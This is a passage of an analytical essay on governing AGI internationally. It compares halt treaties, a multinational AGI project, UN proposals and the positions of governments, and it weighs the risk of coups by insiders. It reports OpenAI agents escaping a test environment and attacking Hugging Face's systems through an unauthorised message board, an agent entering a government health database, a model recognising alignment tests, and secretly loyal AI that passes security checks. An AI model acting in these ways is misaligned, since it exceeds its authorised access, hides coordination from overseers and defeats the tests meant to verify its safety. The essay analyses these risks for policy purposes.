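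No article of the draft distributes money or access to AI models. The main reward for joining is permission to own AI chips and buy more. Barnett and Scher had left benefit sharing during a long halt as an open question, noting that AI would produce gains worth sharing even if it stopped advancing.

### The campaign for a ban

Scher and colleagues accept that governments are not ready to sign, and suggest that the United States and China begin with joint declarations and exchanges of information. Campaigners are trying to create the political will for a treaty. Andrea Miotti, who co-proposed MAGIC in 2023, now runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, published in June in the online magazine Persuasion, Miotti (2026) calls an international prohibition "the only solution".

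The essay leaves out the one laboratory that MAGIC would have allowed to continue. The change may be smaller than it looks, since MAGIC's researchers would also have stopped if they could not prove their systems safe. But Miotti now says no technical solution is in sight, and if so, there is little reason to open the laboratory.

Miotti wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then negotiate a treaty, which members would enforce against outsiders through export controls, sanctions and intelligence sharing. The essay sets no compute limit and doesn't discuss voting. Miotti expects governments to join out of self-interest, reasoning that no country gains if anyone, itself included, builds a system that could overpower it. This argument works only for governments that doubt they could control a superintelligence, because a government confident of controlling one would see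 an advantage in building it.

MIRI's draft mainly restricts training, because Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to do much towards creating superintelligence. They warned that once a model could cause catastrophic harm in use, a treaty would have to control its use as well, which would be more invasive. A treaty negotiated now would probably need those controls, because of models like Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic withheld Mythos from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. Miotti quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Mythos broke into almost all "our classified systems" within hours.

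In July, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, replied to Miotti in Persuasion with *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He argues that computers have only the goals people give them, that no test separates superintelligence from present AI, and that a large data centre could just as well be streaming films. MIRI's draft addresses the practical objections by setting a numerical limit and sending inspectors into data centres, but Scher and colleagues admit that the number is only a proxy for danger.

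A recent incident puts in doubt Kaplan's more important point, the one about goals. An OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Kaplan takes this as evidence that AI only follows instructions, because the model was trying to complete its assigned test. But OpenAI had not asked it to attack another company. A far more capable system that pursued its task in the same way could be very dangerous even without goals of its own.

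By September, lawmakers in both Britain and the United States had taken up the idea (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a ban proposed by Alex Sobel. The government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In Washington, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge U.N.*).

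A permanent ban goes further than MIRI's draft, since MIRI would lift its ban once the danger had passed. The Future of Life Institute, another campaigning organisation, asks for something narrower. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), called on every country to license AI companies and halt the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself. This is close to MacAskill's limit on AI that automates AI research, but Aguirre does not propose a shared project beyond that limit.

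### How a halt would end

MIRI's draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success and experts agreed on the methods. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at earlier arms-control and environmental treaties and found none that defined what success would bring the treaty to an end. Finke then rated seven kinds of conditions for raising a compute limit.

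| Condition | Tracks the real danger | Easy to verify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so that ending the halt takes everyone's consent | Medium | High | The halt may outlast the danger |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Developers can prepare to race when it arrives |
| A member leaves because of extraordinary events | Low | Low | Others may dispute its reasons |
| Progress in safety research and in society's readiness | High | Medium | Nobody has defined how much is enough |
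| Conditions that a new body writes later | Not rated | Not rated | Members may not accept them |
| An absence of AI accidents and attacks | Medium | High | Weak AI may cause no harm while stronger AI would |
| The creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | States may never agree to create it |

Under the last option, the shared project could exceed the limit while everyone else remained bound by it. Governments could then balance progress against safety without racing one another. But Finke notes that the project might become powerful compared with any of its members, which means few governments would want to create it. If the treaty required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the halt by staying out. Ending the halt through a shared project would lead to the kind of monopoly that MAGIC's designers wanted from the start, and governments would still have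 to settle who controlled it.

Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new body would propose conditions for relaxing it. A country could leave with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. If members could not agree on the conditions, the halt would end unless they agreed to extend it by two years. MIRI's halt would instead continue until the United States and China both agreed to end it, so either of them could keep the rest of the world under the limits indefinitely.

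### Who would bear the costs

AI companies and their investors would lose the income they expected from models better than the existing ones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge costs to industry and financial markets without estimating them. Chipmakers would also lose, because the council could cap annual production and the treaty would restrict work on better chips. If the US government took over privately owned chips, taxpayers might have to compensate the owners.

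Many AI researchers would no longer be able to work in their field, and some would have to answer questions from foreign officials about what they were doing instead. Governments might pay them to do harmless work, as an international centre did for Soviet nuclear scientists after the Cold War.

The people who would wait longer for the benefits of AI are harder to count. Kaplan's example in Persuasion is road accidents, which kill more than a million people a year, a toll Kaplan thinks self-driving vehicles could cut by 80 to 90%. MIRI's draft allows AI for self-driving cars and encourages it for drug discovery, so the example is a poor argument against the draft. Slower progress in general-purpose models would be a more serious loss. Kaplan says that researchers across Stanford, from physics to history, report that AI is speeding up their work, and under a halt the models they use would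 improve little. Under a halt meant to keep everyone safe, some patients could die waiting for treatments that better models would have helped to find.

Countries without frontier developers would lose little existing business, but they would give up most of their chance to build any. MacAskill's plan at least offers them a share of the project's profits.

### Power under a halt and under a monopoly

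Advocates of a halt can fairly say that it creates no superintelligence for anyone to seize. MacAskill's project would eventually own one, and whoever took over the project might be able to rule without anyone's cooperation. The treaty's Executive Council would depend on inspectors, officials and soldiers, who could refuse to carry out its decisions. Scher and colleagues compare their treaty mainly with the present course, on which they think between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence. They concede that governments could abuse the treaty's controls.

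The council would still have a great deal of power over other countries. It could limit the world's supply of AI chips, have the final say on which research was illegal, and recommend force against violators. The draft provides for devices that would let the council switch off chips remotely. The technical body would have to share everything it learned, which could include details of other countries' AI projects, with the United States and China, but no other member would have a right to all of this information.

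A halt would also preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. Companies could keep their most powerful existing models to themselves, and nobody else could legally train models as capable. Scher and colleagues say the treaty would give up the American lead, but American companies might still have the best models for as long as the limits lasted.

The United States and China would also keep most of the world's AI chips, though under inspection. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips, which would give the world more warning if a country tried to build superintelligence, but decided the chips were too useful to destroy. If the treaty collapsed, the two council members could resume the race almost at once, while most other countries would have to start by buying chips.

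## A UN convention, observatory and agency, and how governments have answered

MIRI's draft treaty would let two governments set limits for the whole world, and MacAskill's project would begin with nine governments. Supporters of a UN approach argue that all 193 UN members should have a say because AGI would affect every country, including the great majority that will never build it. Their plans would require less of companies than a halt or a monopoly would, at least at first.

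### Why the United Nations

In 2024 the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly (UNCPGA), a body of former Assembly presidents, asked for a panel of experts on AGI. They thought earlier UN work had concentrated on narrower kinds of AI. Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a futures research group, chaired the nine-member panel. Its other members included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue. The Millennium Project released the panel's report in May 2025 and said it had gone to the President of the General Assembly (*High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025)). The report is non-binding advice to the UN, because former presidents hold no office, but Oneindia's *UN Flags Risks Of Advancing Human-Like AI, Calls For Urgent Action* presented it as a warning from the United Nations itself.

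UNCPGA's *Gobernanza de la Transición hacia la Inteligencia Artificial General (IAG)* (2025) gives the panel's argument in Spanish. Like Hogarth, the panel worries about the race to build AGI, but it stresses that the harm would spread beyond the country that ran the race. An AGI that escaped control, or helped terrorists build a biological weapon, could hurt people anywhere.

One of the six dangers the panel lists is the concentration of power. If AGI stayed in the hands of a few nations, companies or elite groups, they could make their economic dominance permanent and gain global monopolies over innovation and industrial production. Glenn and his colleagues therefore see entrenched power as a reason for international control, though critics think such control would probably entrench power itself. The panel also counts lost benefits as a danger, since badly managed AGI might never deliver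 the cures and relief from poverty it could make possible.

To deal with all this, the panel wants a process that represents every nation and reduces geopolitical divisions, and it thinks only the UN can currently provide one. An earlier group of UN advisers, the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, made the same point in terms of fairness in *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). They objected to leaving decisions to a few developers, or to the countries that host them, when most of the people affected have no say. They counted 118 countries that had taken part in none of seven leading AI initiatives outside the UN.

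The fairness argument is the more convincing of the two. A country with no AI industry could still suffer a pandemic that someone designed with AI, so it has a good claim to be heard before others take that risk. It is less clear that hearing from everyone would make the world safer. A handful of governments control the chips and the companies, so a vote by the other 180 or so would have no effect unless those few complied. Scher and colleagues see the same urgency but would give the decisions to two countries, because two can agree faster.

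### What Glenn's panel recommended

The panel asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and to consider four measures there.

| Measure | What it would do | What it would leave to companies and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Special session | Let every UN member debate AGI and the four measures below | All decisions about AI, since the Assembly can only recommend rules to its members |
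| Global AGI Observatory | Track research and development and give governments early warning of dangers | What to build, and probably what to disclose, since the panel gives the observatory no power to demand information |
| Certification system | Identify good practice and certify that AGI is secure and trustworthy | Whether to require a certificate before anyone sells or uses a system |
| Framework convention | Set common goals, levels of risk and "red lines" that nobody may cross | Whether to join, and how to write the detailed rules |
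| Feasibility study for a UN agency | Examine whether an AGI agency could work and what it should do | Whether to create the agency at all |

The observatory would be the easiest of these to set up, because it could draw on scientific work that the UN already supports. It would also help governments that cannot afford to test models themselves. But if it relied on what companies chose to publish, it would probably miss the secret projects that matter most.

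Certification is a harder technical problem, because the panel wants certifiers to verify that an AGI shares human values, stays under control and does not deceive people. The panel also says that leading developers have no viable proposal for preventing the worst risks with high confidence, and it cites a finding that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 often recognised when researchers were testing its alignment. A certifier who tested a model like that might learn only how it behaves during tests. Checking whether a company guards its model weights properly would be much easier, so early certificates might be much better evidence of security than of alignment.

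Going without a certificate must also have consequences. The UN advisers of 2024 give the example of civil aviation, where governments enforce the International Civil Aviation Organization's safety standards by restricting access to their markets. A plane that leaves New York can therefore land in Geneva without a new safety audit. AI certification could work the same way if enough large markets required it.

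#### How the convention could grow

In a framework convention, governments first agree on goals and procedures, then negotiate specific duties in separate agreements called protocols. The UN climate convention, for example, took effect in 1994, and its Kyoto Protocol, which set the first binding targets for cutting emissions, took effect 11 years later.

Glenn's panel cites a similar design for AI, *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* by Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024). Its suggested protocol on safety and security would require no international rules for low-risk AI. Developers of higher-risk AI would need licences under common safety standards, and there would be tight limits on who could develop and run very high-risk AI. The panel adds possible joint research facilities for higher-risk AGI, along with tripwires, which are warning signs that would trigger further action.

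A convention that began with technical standards could therefore end up including a shared laboratory, like the one proposed in MAGIC, and a ban on some kinds of development. Normally a protocol binds only the countries that ratify it, so a government could accept the convention and refuse the later restrictions. This protects small countries from rules that others write, but it also lets the United States or China stay out of the only protocol that would slow their companies down.

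The panel wants the benefits of AGI shared equitably but, unlike MacAskill, proposes no formula. It also proposes no voting rule for any of the new bodies and no way to inspect military AGI. Negotiators would have to settle these questions, and the answers would largely determine who gained power. One vote per country would give 40 small states more influence than the United States and China combined, while votes in proportion to computing power would give those two countries more influence than the 40 small states.

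The proposed agency is the least developed idea of the four. The panel mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a possible model, but warns that AGI would be much more complicated to govern. Licensing might remain with national governments. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a May 2026 presentation to the former presidents, Glenn (2026) suggested asking the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, to write a model law under which each country would issue its own AGI licenses.

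#### The timetable

All nine panel members thought AGI could arrive before 2030. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human performance in most cognitive tasks, a less demanding definition than Forethought's because the AI need not be cheaper than human workers. In the presentation, Glenn calls systems at this level "early AGI" and reports that some people think they already exist. He says the next stage, AI that rewrites its own code and keeps improving itself, could come in two to five years.

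A convention that moved at the speed of the climate talks would arrive too late. The panel recognized this and called for fast action on the agency study, but a year after its report, Glenn was still listing a request for the special session among the ideas for discussion. David Wood, a futurist who welcomed the report on the blog dw2, had said from the start that he doubted the General Assembly would ever pay enough attention to the subject (dw2 (2025), *Governance of the transition to AGI*).

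### Why the UN's earlier advisers did not recommend an agency

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had already asked experts on his High-level Advisory Body to consider an international AI agency as part of their work, including what it might do, what form it might take and when it might begin. The group started work in October 2023 and decided in September 2024 not to recommend an agency. After consultations around the world, its members concluded that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

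They proposed seven smaller measures instead, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a small AI office inside the UN. A global fund would help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and models, such as a small model that could train farmers in their own language. It would not try to give them frontier AI, since even the richest countries and companies struggle to get enough computing power for that. Countries that used the fund would be better off, but they would gain no influence over what OpenAI or DeepSeek trained next.

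The advisers did describe circumstances that might justify an agency later:

- the prospect that someone would develop AI that people could not control or contain
- the use of AI systems that nobody could trace back to a person, company or government
- signs that AI was becoming superintelligent

In that case, an agency could set safety standards, monitor systems that threatened international peace, investigate accidents and check whether countries kept their promises. It might also coordinate emergency responses and promote peaceful uses of AI. Glenn's panel was considerably less specific about its own agency, but only the panel wanted governments to start work on one.

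The disagreement was about timing. The advisers admitted that AI develops so fast that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear. They hoped that regular scientific assessments would prevent a surprise. But they assigned nobody to decide when the conditions had been met, and "the prospect" of uncontrollable AI is vague enough for any government to deny. After the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, a government that wanted an agency could reasonably argue that the first condition had already been met.

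### What the UN has built so far

Governments quickly accepted two of the advisers' ideas. In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, they promised to create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI, according to a presentation by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*.

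The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence and has no authority over developers. One of its two chairs is Bengio, who had served on Glenn's panel. The scientific panel published a preliminary report in July 2026. At the launch, the United Nations urged governments not to wait for the final version, because the longer AI advanced without shared rules, the less say they would have in the outcome. The following week, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres attended the opening of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The Dialogue cannot order companies or governments to do anything.

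Neither body was set up to deal with AGI specifically. Bengio told Glenn that the Scientific Panel had no working group on AGI, only one on misalignment and related security problems. Most of its members worried more about present harms, inequality, human rights and the environment. Bengio expected them to mention deception by AI but to leave out loss of control as a plausible consequence. He said that ordinary academics, as well as members with ties to industry, were resisting the more hypothetical topics.

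This resistance matters for the plan to build an AGI observatory on top of the Panel, because a body that represents all countries will reflect their priorities, and many of them have more immediate concerns than superintelligence. Events may be changing the Panel's emphasis, however. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that in September the Panel published an account of how OpenAI's agents had coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through an unauthorised message board.

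### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026 France, which held the Security Council's rotating presidency, convened ministers to discuss the risks of frontier AI. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the possibility of people losing control of them. France justified the meeting by arguing that AI makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, chemistry and biology easier to obtain. The same day, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered a government database of health statistics.

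Bengio asked for the most. He said that no country alone could contain catastrophic misuse, concentration of power or loss of control. He wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). He also called for the licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026)), though no existing UN body can refuse a developer permission to build a model.

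Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council that the most important decisions about AI "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026)). He said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could align, monitor and secure them. He recommended that governments adopt common standards for measuring abilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of security flaws. In Xinhua's account, he did not propose giving anyone the power to reject a company's evidence. In May, Glenn had quoted him as expecting that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, which would go further than these recommendations.

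Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents, and ways for states to verify one another's commitments. Verification would bring inspectors, or devices that do their work, closer to the companies' computers. The stricter regimes, including MIRI's, would also need verification as a first step.

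All three men asked for some form of incident reporting. Companies would lose their secrecy after an accident but remain free to decide what to build, so this is probably the easiest measure to agree on. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted to go further and make companies share complete records of what their agents had done. He thought the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, and he recommended open-source models to spread control among more companies and countries. The kind of licensing system Bengio wants might restrict some of those models.

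The Security Council is the obvious place to enforce a future convention because its orders can bind every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. The Council could act against a secret AI project in a small country if none of the five objected, but the United States or China could block action against its own. A universal convention that relied on the Council would therefore shield the leading AI powers from enforcement, much as MIRI's two-member Executive Council would.

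Guterres has pressed governments to move faster. Shortly before the September meetings, he named runaway AI as one of three existential threats, alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality. In Barbados on 23 November, he called for an international framework within a year. His term ends on 31 December, so most of that work would fall to the next secretary-general, who can bring governments together but has no power to make them sign.

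### Why the United States refuses

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration complained that international efforts to govern AI often promote burdensome rules and cultural agendas at odds with American values, and that the Chinese Communist Party has growing influence over them (CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*). At the Security Council that September, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected all attempts by international organisations to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Briefly's *U.S. breaks with UN on global AI oversight*). The United States argued that each country should keep control of its own AI policy and that the UN was the wrong place to manage the technology, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*.

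Kratsios repeated the refusal at the New Delhi summit in February 2026, saying that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). He also accused the UN's Global Dialogue, whose first session was still five months away, of maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear", and cited nuclear power as a warning of how fear can harm a technology (Kratsios's *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026)).

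The administration does want other countries to follow common standards, provided they are American. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes a July 2025 executive order that promotes the export of American AI together with American standards and governance models. A government that buys such a system gets a useful product and can switch suppliers later if a good alternative exists, but it gets no vote on how the developer trains the next version.

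By the summer of 2026 US officials were somewhat more open to cooperation. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the White House was "highly skeptical" of supranational bodies but saw benefits in working with partners on particular security threats (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026)). In September Kratsios joined the Security Council meeting but warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States might therefore accept a shared incident-reporting system but still reject a convention with licensing or inspections.

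The complaint about bureaucracy has some merit, because a slow or badly informed agency could delay useful systems without making dangerous ones safer. But the United States also has the most to lose from any arrangement that gives other countries a vote. Its companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and it can now decide alone whether to regulate them.

### Why China supports a UN role

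China says it wants the UN to be the main channel for governing AI. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council in September that AI belongs to all humanity and must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He called for developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice, and for governments to align their rules and technical standards in a framework with broad support (Xinhua, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类*, 2026). In late July, he had promised that China would consult other countries through the UN on major AI governance questions (China Daily, 2026).

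Fu's reasons also suit China's interests. He criticised exclusive technology blocs that force countries to choose sides, saying they hold back progress, harm smaller countries and split the world into incompatible systems. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so an end to such blocs would help Chinese developers. Fu also encouraged countries to share open-source technology, in which Chinese companies are strong. China can also expect more support in the General Assembly, where developing countries form a majority, than in a group of America's allies.

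China has also promoted an organisation of its own, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which is now based in Shanghai. Fu called it the first intergovernmental body devoted to AI and invited more countries to join. It could complement the UN's work, but it also gives China a forum in which it may have more influence than it has at the UN.

The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) fairly describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. Fu asked for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, and for people to keep the final decision over military AI. In Xinhua's account, he offered no cap on training and no access to Chinese laboratories for foreign inspectors. China gives up little by supporting the UN while UN bodies can only talk and publish.

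### Talks between the two

Glenn has argued that fear of an AGI race should lead rivals to reach agreements, as shared fear of an uncontrolled arms race did during the Cold War, when many people thought nuclear war was inevitable (Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence*). This hope is reasonable, but Washington and Moscow negotiated many of the most important limits on their arsenals directly with each other. The example therefore supports talks between the United States and China at least as well as a global convention.

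Such talks have begun. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control, as Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that promise, according to Voice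 of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

These are small steps, and neither country has accepted a limit on what its companies may train. But these two governments' consent matters most, so if they later agreed on stricter rules between themselves, they could settle the terms before other countries had a say. The UN might then be asked only to approve them.

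### What other governments want

Artificial intelligence came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, whereas only five delegations had raised it four years earlier. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects the positions of countries outside the Western AI powers and China. Those positions differ a good deal.

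President Erdoğan of Türkiye said a common legal framework was long overdue and urged countries to move faster towards a UN convention on AI. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, focused more on the benefits. He proposed a "Global AI Universal Basic Society", in which AI would improve healthcare, social security, work, housing and culture, and a Global AI Hub to ensure that no country missed out on the basic gains. Pakistan supported calls to slow the development of frontier AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping".

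Negotiators could try to satisfy all three by combining safety rules with shared benefits in one convention. South Korea makes much of the advanced memory that AI chips need, so it could bargain over the terms in a way that Pakistan could not. The burden would fall mainly on the United States and China, since their companies would have to accept the restrictions and their governments might have to pay for some of the benefits.

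Other countries could adopt an AI convention without the United States and China. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. An AI convention might have more effect, because AI companies want foreign customers. If the European Union, India, Japan and Brazil all refused to admit uncertified systems, American and Chinese developers would have a strong commercial reason to seek certificates, though they could still train any system they liked at home.

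## The objection that those inside the controlling body would keep the power

A UN panel that only publishes reports gives its members little power to abuse. A body that alone could build AGI would have far more, and critics fear that a few people inside it would use its systems to overpower the governments that created it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A monopoly on AGI gives whoever controls it abilities that nobody else has.
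2. AI can replace the soldiers, officials and workers whose refusal has held rulers in check.
3. No rival developers remain who could resist abuse or expose it.
4. A small group inside the body could therefore take power and keep it.

The conclusion needs all three premises. If they were independent and each had an even chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be one in eight. But AI that could run an army would probably also give its owner a large military lead, so anyone who accepts the second premise should find the first more likely.

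### Abilities that nobody else has

Superintelligence might let a state remove its enemies' ability to threaten nuclear retaliation, either by finding their submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defence with no gaps. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, discuss these fears and note that some writers think the first state to build superintelligence could take over the world. An international project that built it first would have the same abilities.

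James Fearon, a political scientist they cite, thinks rivals could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough before its owner gains much from it. New weapons also have to be procured and produced, which would give other countries some time to respond.

These are good reasons to doubt that one project could rule the world, but weaker reasons to doubt that insiders could take over the project's own member countries. A group that wanted to rule the United States, for example, would not have to find Russia's submarines. Strong secrecy, which is central to MAGIC, would also make the project harder to spy on.

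### Replacing the people who could refuse

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers held back from using force against the lawmakers, whereas drones that obeyed only the president would have used it if ordered to. The lawmakers voted to end martial law, which lasted about six hours.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* argues that military and political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, which could let a very small group, or even one person, stage a coup in an established democracy. Ordinary workers would lose influence too, because a strike does little harm to a ruler whose economy runs on AI.

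One objection is that a ruler would need people's help to replace them with machines. Legislators would have to pay for the machines, manufacturers would have to build them, and generals would have to hand over their weapons. They could refuse while the ruler still depended on them, and the change would probably take years and be hard to hide.

But they might agree to each step for ordinary reasons. *Stable totalitarianism*, an article by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says there is strong resistance today to leaving military decisions to AI, but that competition could weaken it if AI proved much faster and more efficient than human officers. A worldwide monopoly might reduce this competitive pressure, since no other country would have equally good AI, but most of it would remain if only nine countries shared the monopoly.

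### No rivals to resist or expose abuse

If several companies had AGI, a government could use one company's systems to check another's for hidden aims, or to defend itself against another's systems. A legal monopoly would remove that option. Courts, journalists and the member governments' intelligence services could still scrutinise the project, but they might not understand what its systems were doing.

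*Mythos and AI-enabled coups* gives a reason to doubt that anyone could keep such an advantage. It says advances in AI have always spread rapidly, and it expects Anthropic's competitors, and eventually open models, to match Mythos's hacking ability. This fairly describes a competitive industry, but MAGIC's worldwide ban and chip controls are meant to stop the spread. Past experience would be a poor guide if those measures worked, though if they failed, the project would have no monopoly to abuse.

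Coups would still be a danger if the monopoly failed and there were several developers. The same article warns that a small group with a system like Mythos could attack important computer networks at a critical moment, without first gaining overwhelming force.

The assumption that no rivals remain fits MAGIC better than it fits MacAskill's plan, which might never include China. A Chinese rival could then resist insiders who tried to extend their rule beyond the member countries.

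### Keeping power once taken

80,000 Hours says that outside rivals, resistance at home and succession have ended past totalitarian regimes. Advanced AI might help a ruler overcome all three. It could detect opponents before they became strong. After the ruler's death, it could keep pursuing the same goals, with error-correcting software to prevent them from changing.

80,000 Hours still puts the chance of such a regime over roughly the next century below 1%. Its estimate assumes that a dictator with the technical means to gain permanent control would have only a 5% chance of succeeding if they tried, partly because the rest of the world would fight back. 80,000 Hours calls the calculation highly simplified, and different guesses could easily produce a much higher or lower answer. The critics' case doesn't depend on the regime being permanent, since thirty years of dictatorship would be bad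 enough.

A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* gives another reason to doubt that the plotters would keep power. They would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could hardly have people oversee it at the same time. If the AI had its own aims, it could then easily take power from them. This should discourage any plotter who thinks alignment is unsolved, but everyone else would lose control either way.

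### How a takeover could happen

A head of state could take over the project. Under MacAskill's plan, the United States would host half the computing capacity, and the contractors would probably be American companies. A president could claim that national security required direct control, then have the project's systems set up to follow only White House orders. If those systems had also replaced many soldiers and officials, Congress and the courts might find nobody willing to enforce their decisions.

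This could happen more easily in a purely American project. Barnett and Scher list authoritarian power grabs among the failures such a project would have to avoid. In a joint project, the other founders would have a strong reason to object, and their own computing capacity and chip supplies would give them bargaining power. But they would have to act quickly, because that power would shrink as the president's systems improved.

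Project leaders could also act without any government. *AI-enabled coups* describes AI systems that are secretly loyal to the people who built them. Such systems would pass security tests, and governments would deploy them in armies and ministries, where they would later follow the leader's orders. If each generation of AI helped to train the next, an early loyalty might pass to later systems. The plot would need few people, especially once AI did most of the research and fewer employees could notice it.

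The designs differ in how well they would guard against insiders keeping the power. MAGIC's secrecy rules would let few scientists see the whole training process, and might stop anyone who noticed a problem from reporting it. In MacAskill's project, each founding government would have a reason to check the systems, because it would worry that they secretly served another founder.

Officials could keep power without a coup by extending emergency powers. Suppose a project's managers could suspend outside oversight during a crisis. They would know more than anyone else about whether the crisis was over, and secrecy rules would stop outsiders from checking. The managers might sincerely believe the danger continued. Forethought warns that a few senior people could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at strategy and persuasion. Such systems could help them argue for one extension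 after another.

MIRI's draft treaty limits insiders' power in one respect, since emergency changes lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them. MacAskill's interim terms can last for five years after AGI. By then, the people running the project might have a superintelligence to advise them in negotiations over replacement terms.

### Whether good intentions would be enough

Some critics think a single AGI project would be wrong even if decent people ran it. They compare it to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which offers its owner power over everyone else and corrupts even people who want to use it for good. A project strong enough to take over the world would leave all other countries, companies and people dependent on its goodwill. Many of them might like the results, but they would be like slaves with a kind master who could change his mind at any time.

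On this view, persuading people or selling them things is a legitimate way to gain influence because they can refuse. But a private company that grew through honest trade could lose its legitimacy too if it built a superintelligence that made it stronger than any government, because its customers could no longer refuse. The argument is therefore a reason to worry about anyone who gains that much power, and doesn't by itself favour leaving AGI to companies.

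The comparison with the Ring also applies to how power corrupts. People behave well partly because they depend on others with similar power. Someone who no longer needs anyone's cooperation has less reason to behave well, and a project that promised such a position would attract people who wanted it.

A coalition of nations reduces the problem, since its members would still have to deal with one another. But the critics think even a coalition might need the support of its members' citizens, and preferably their oversight, to be legitimate. Both would be hard to arrange if AI improved very fast, because a project could become impossible to stop before parliaments had debated it properly. A slower transition, or AI that helped with consultation, would improve the chances of securing them.

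Relying on citizens' support would also leave out most of the world. The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have about 760 million people, roughly 9% of humanity. Other countries could accept the rules in return for income and access to models, but this would be a weak form of consent, because a country that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade with the members. A coalition is better than a single ruler or government, but for most of humanity it would still be an outside power they could not remove.

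### The older worry about a world government

The economist Bryan Caplan raised a similar concern about attempts to prevent global catastrophes in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). He argued that exaggerated fears of disaster could lead to a world government, which could turn into something worse than the original danger. He estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

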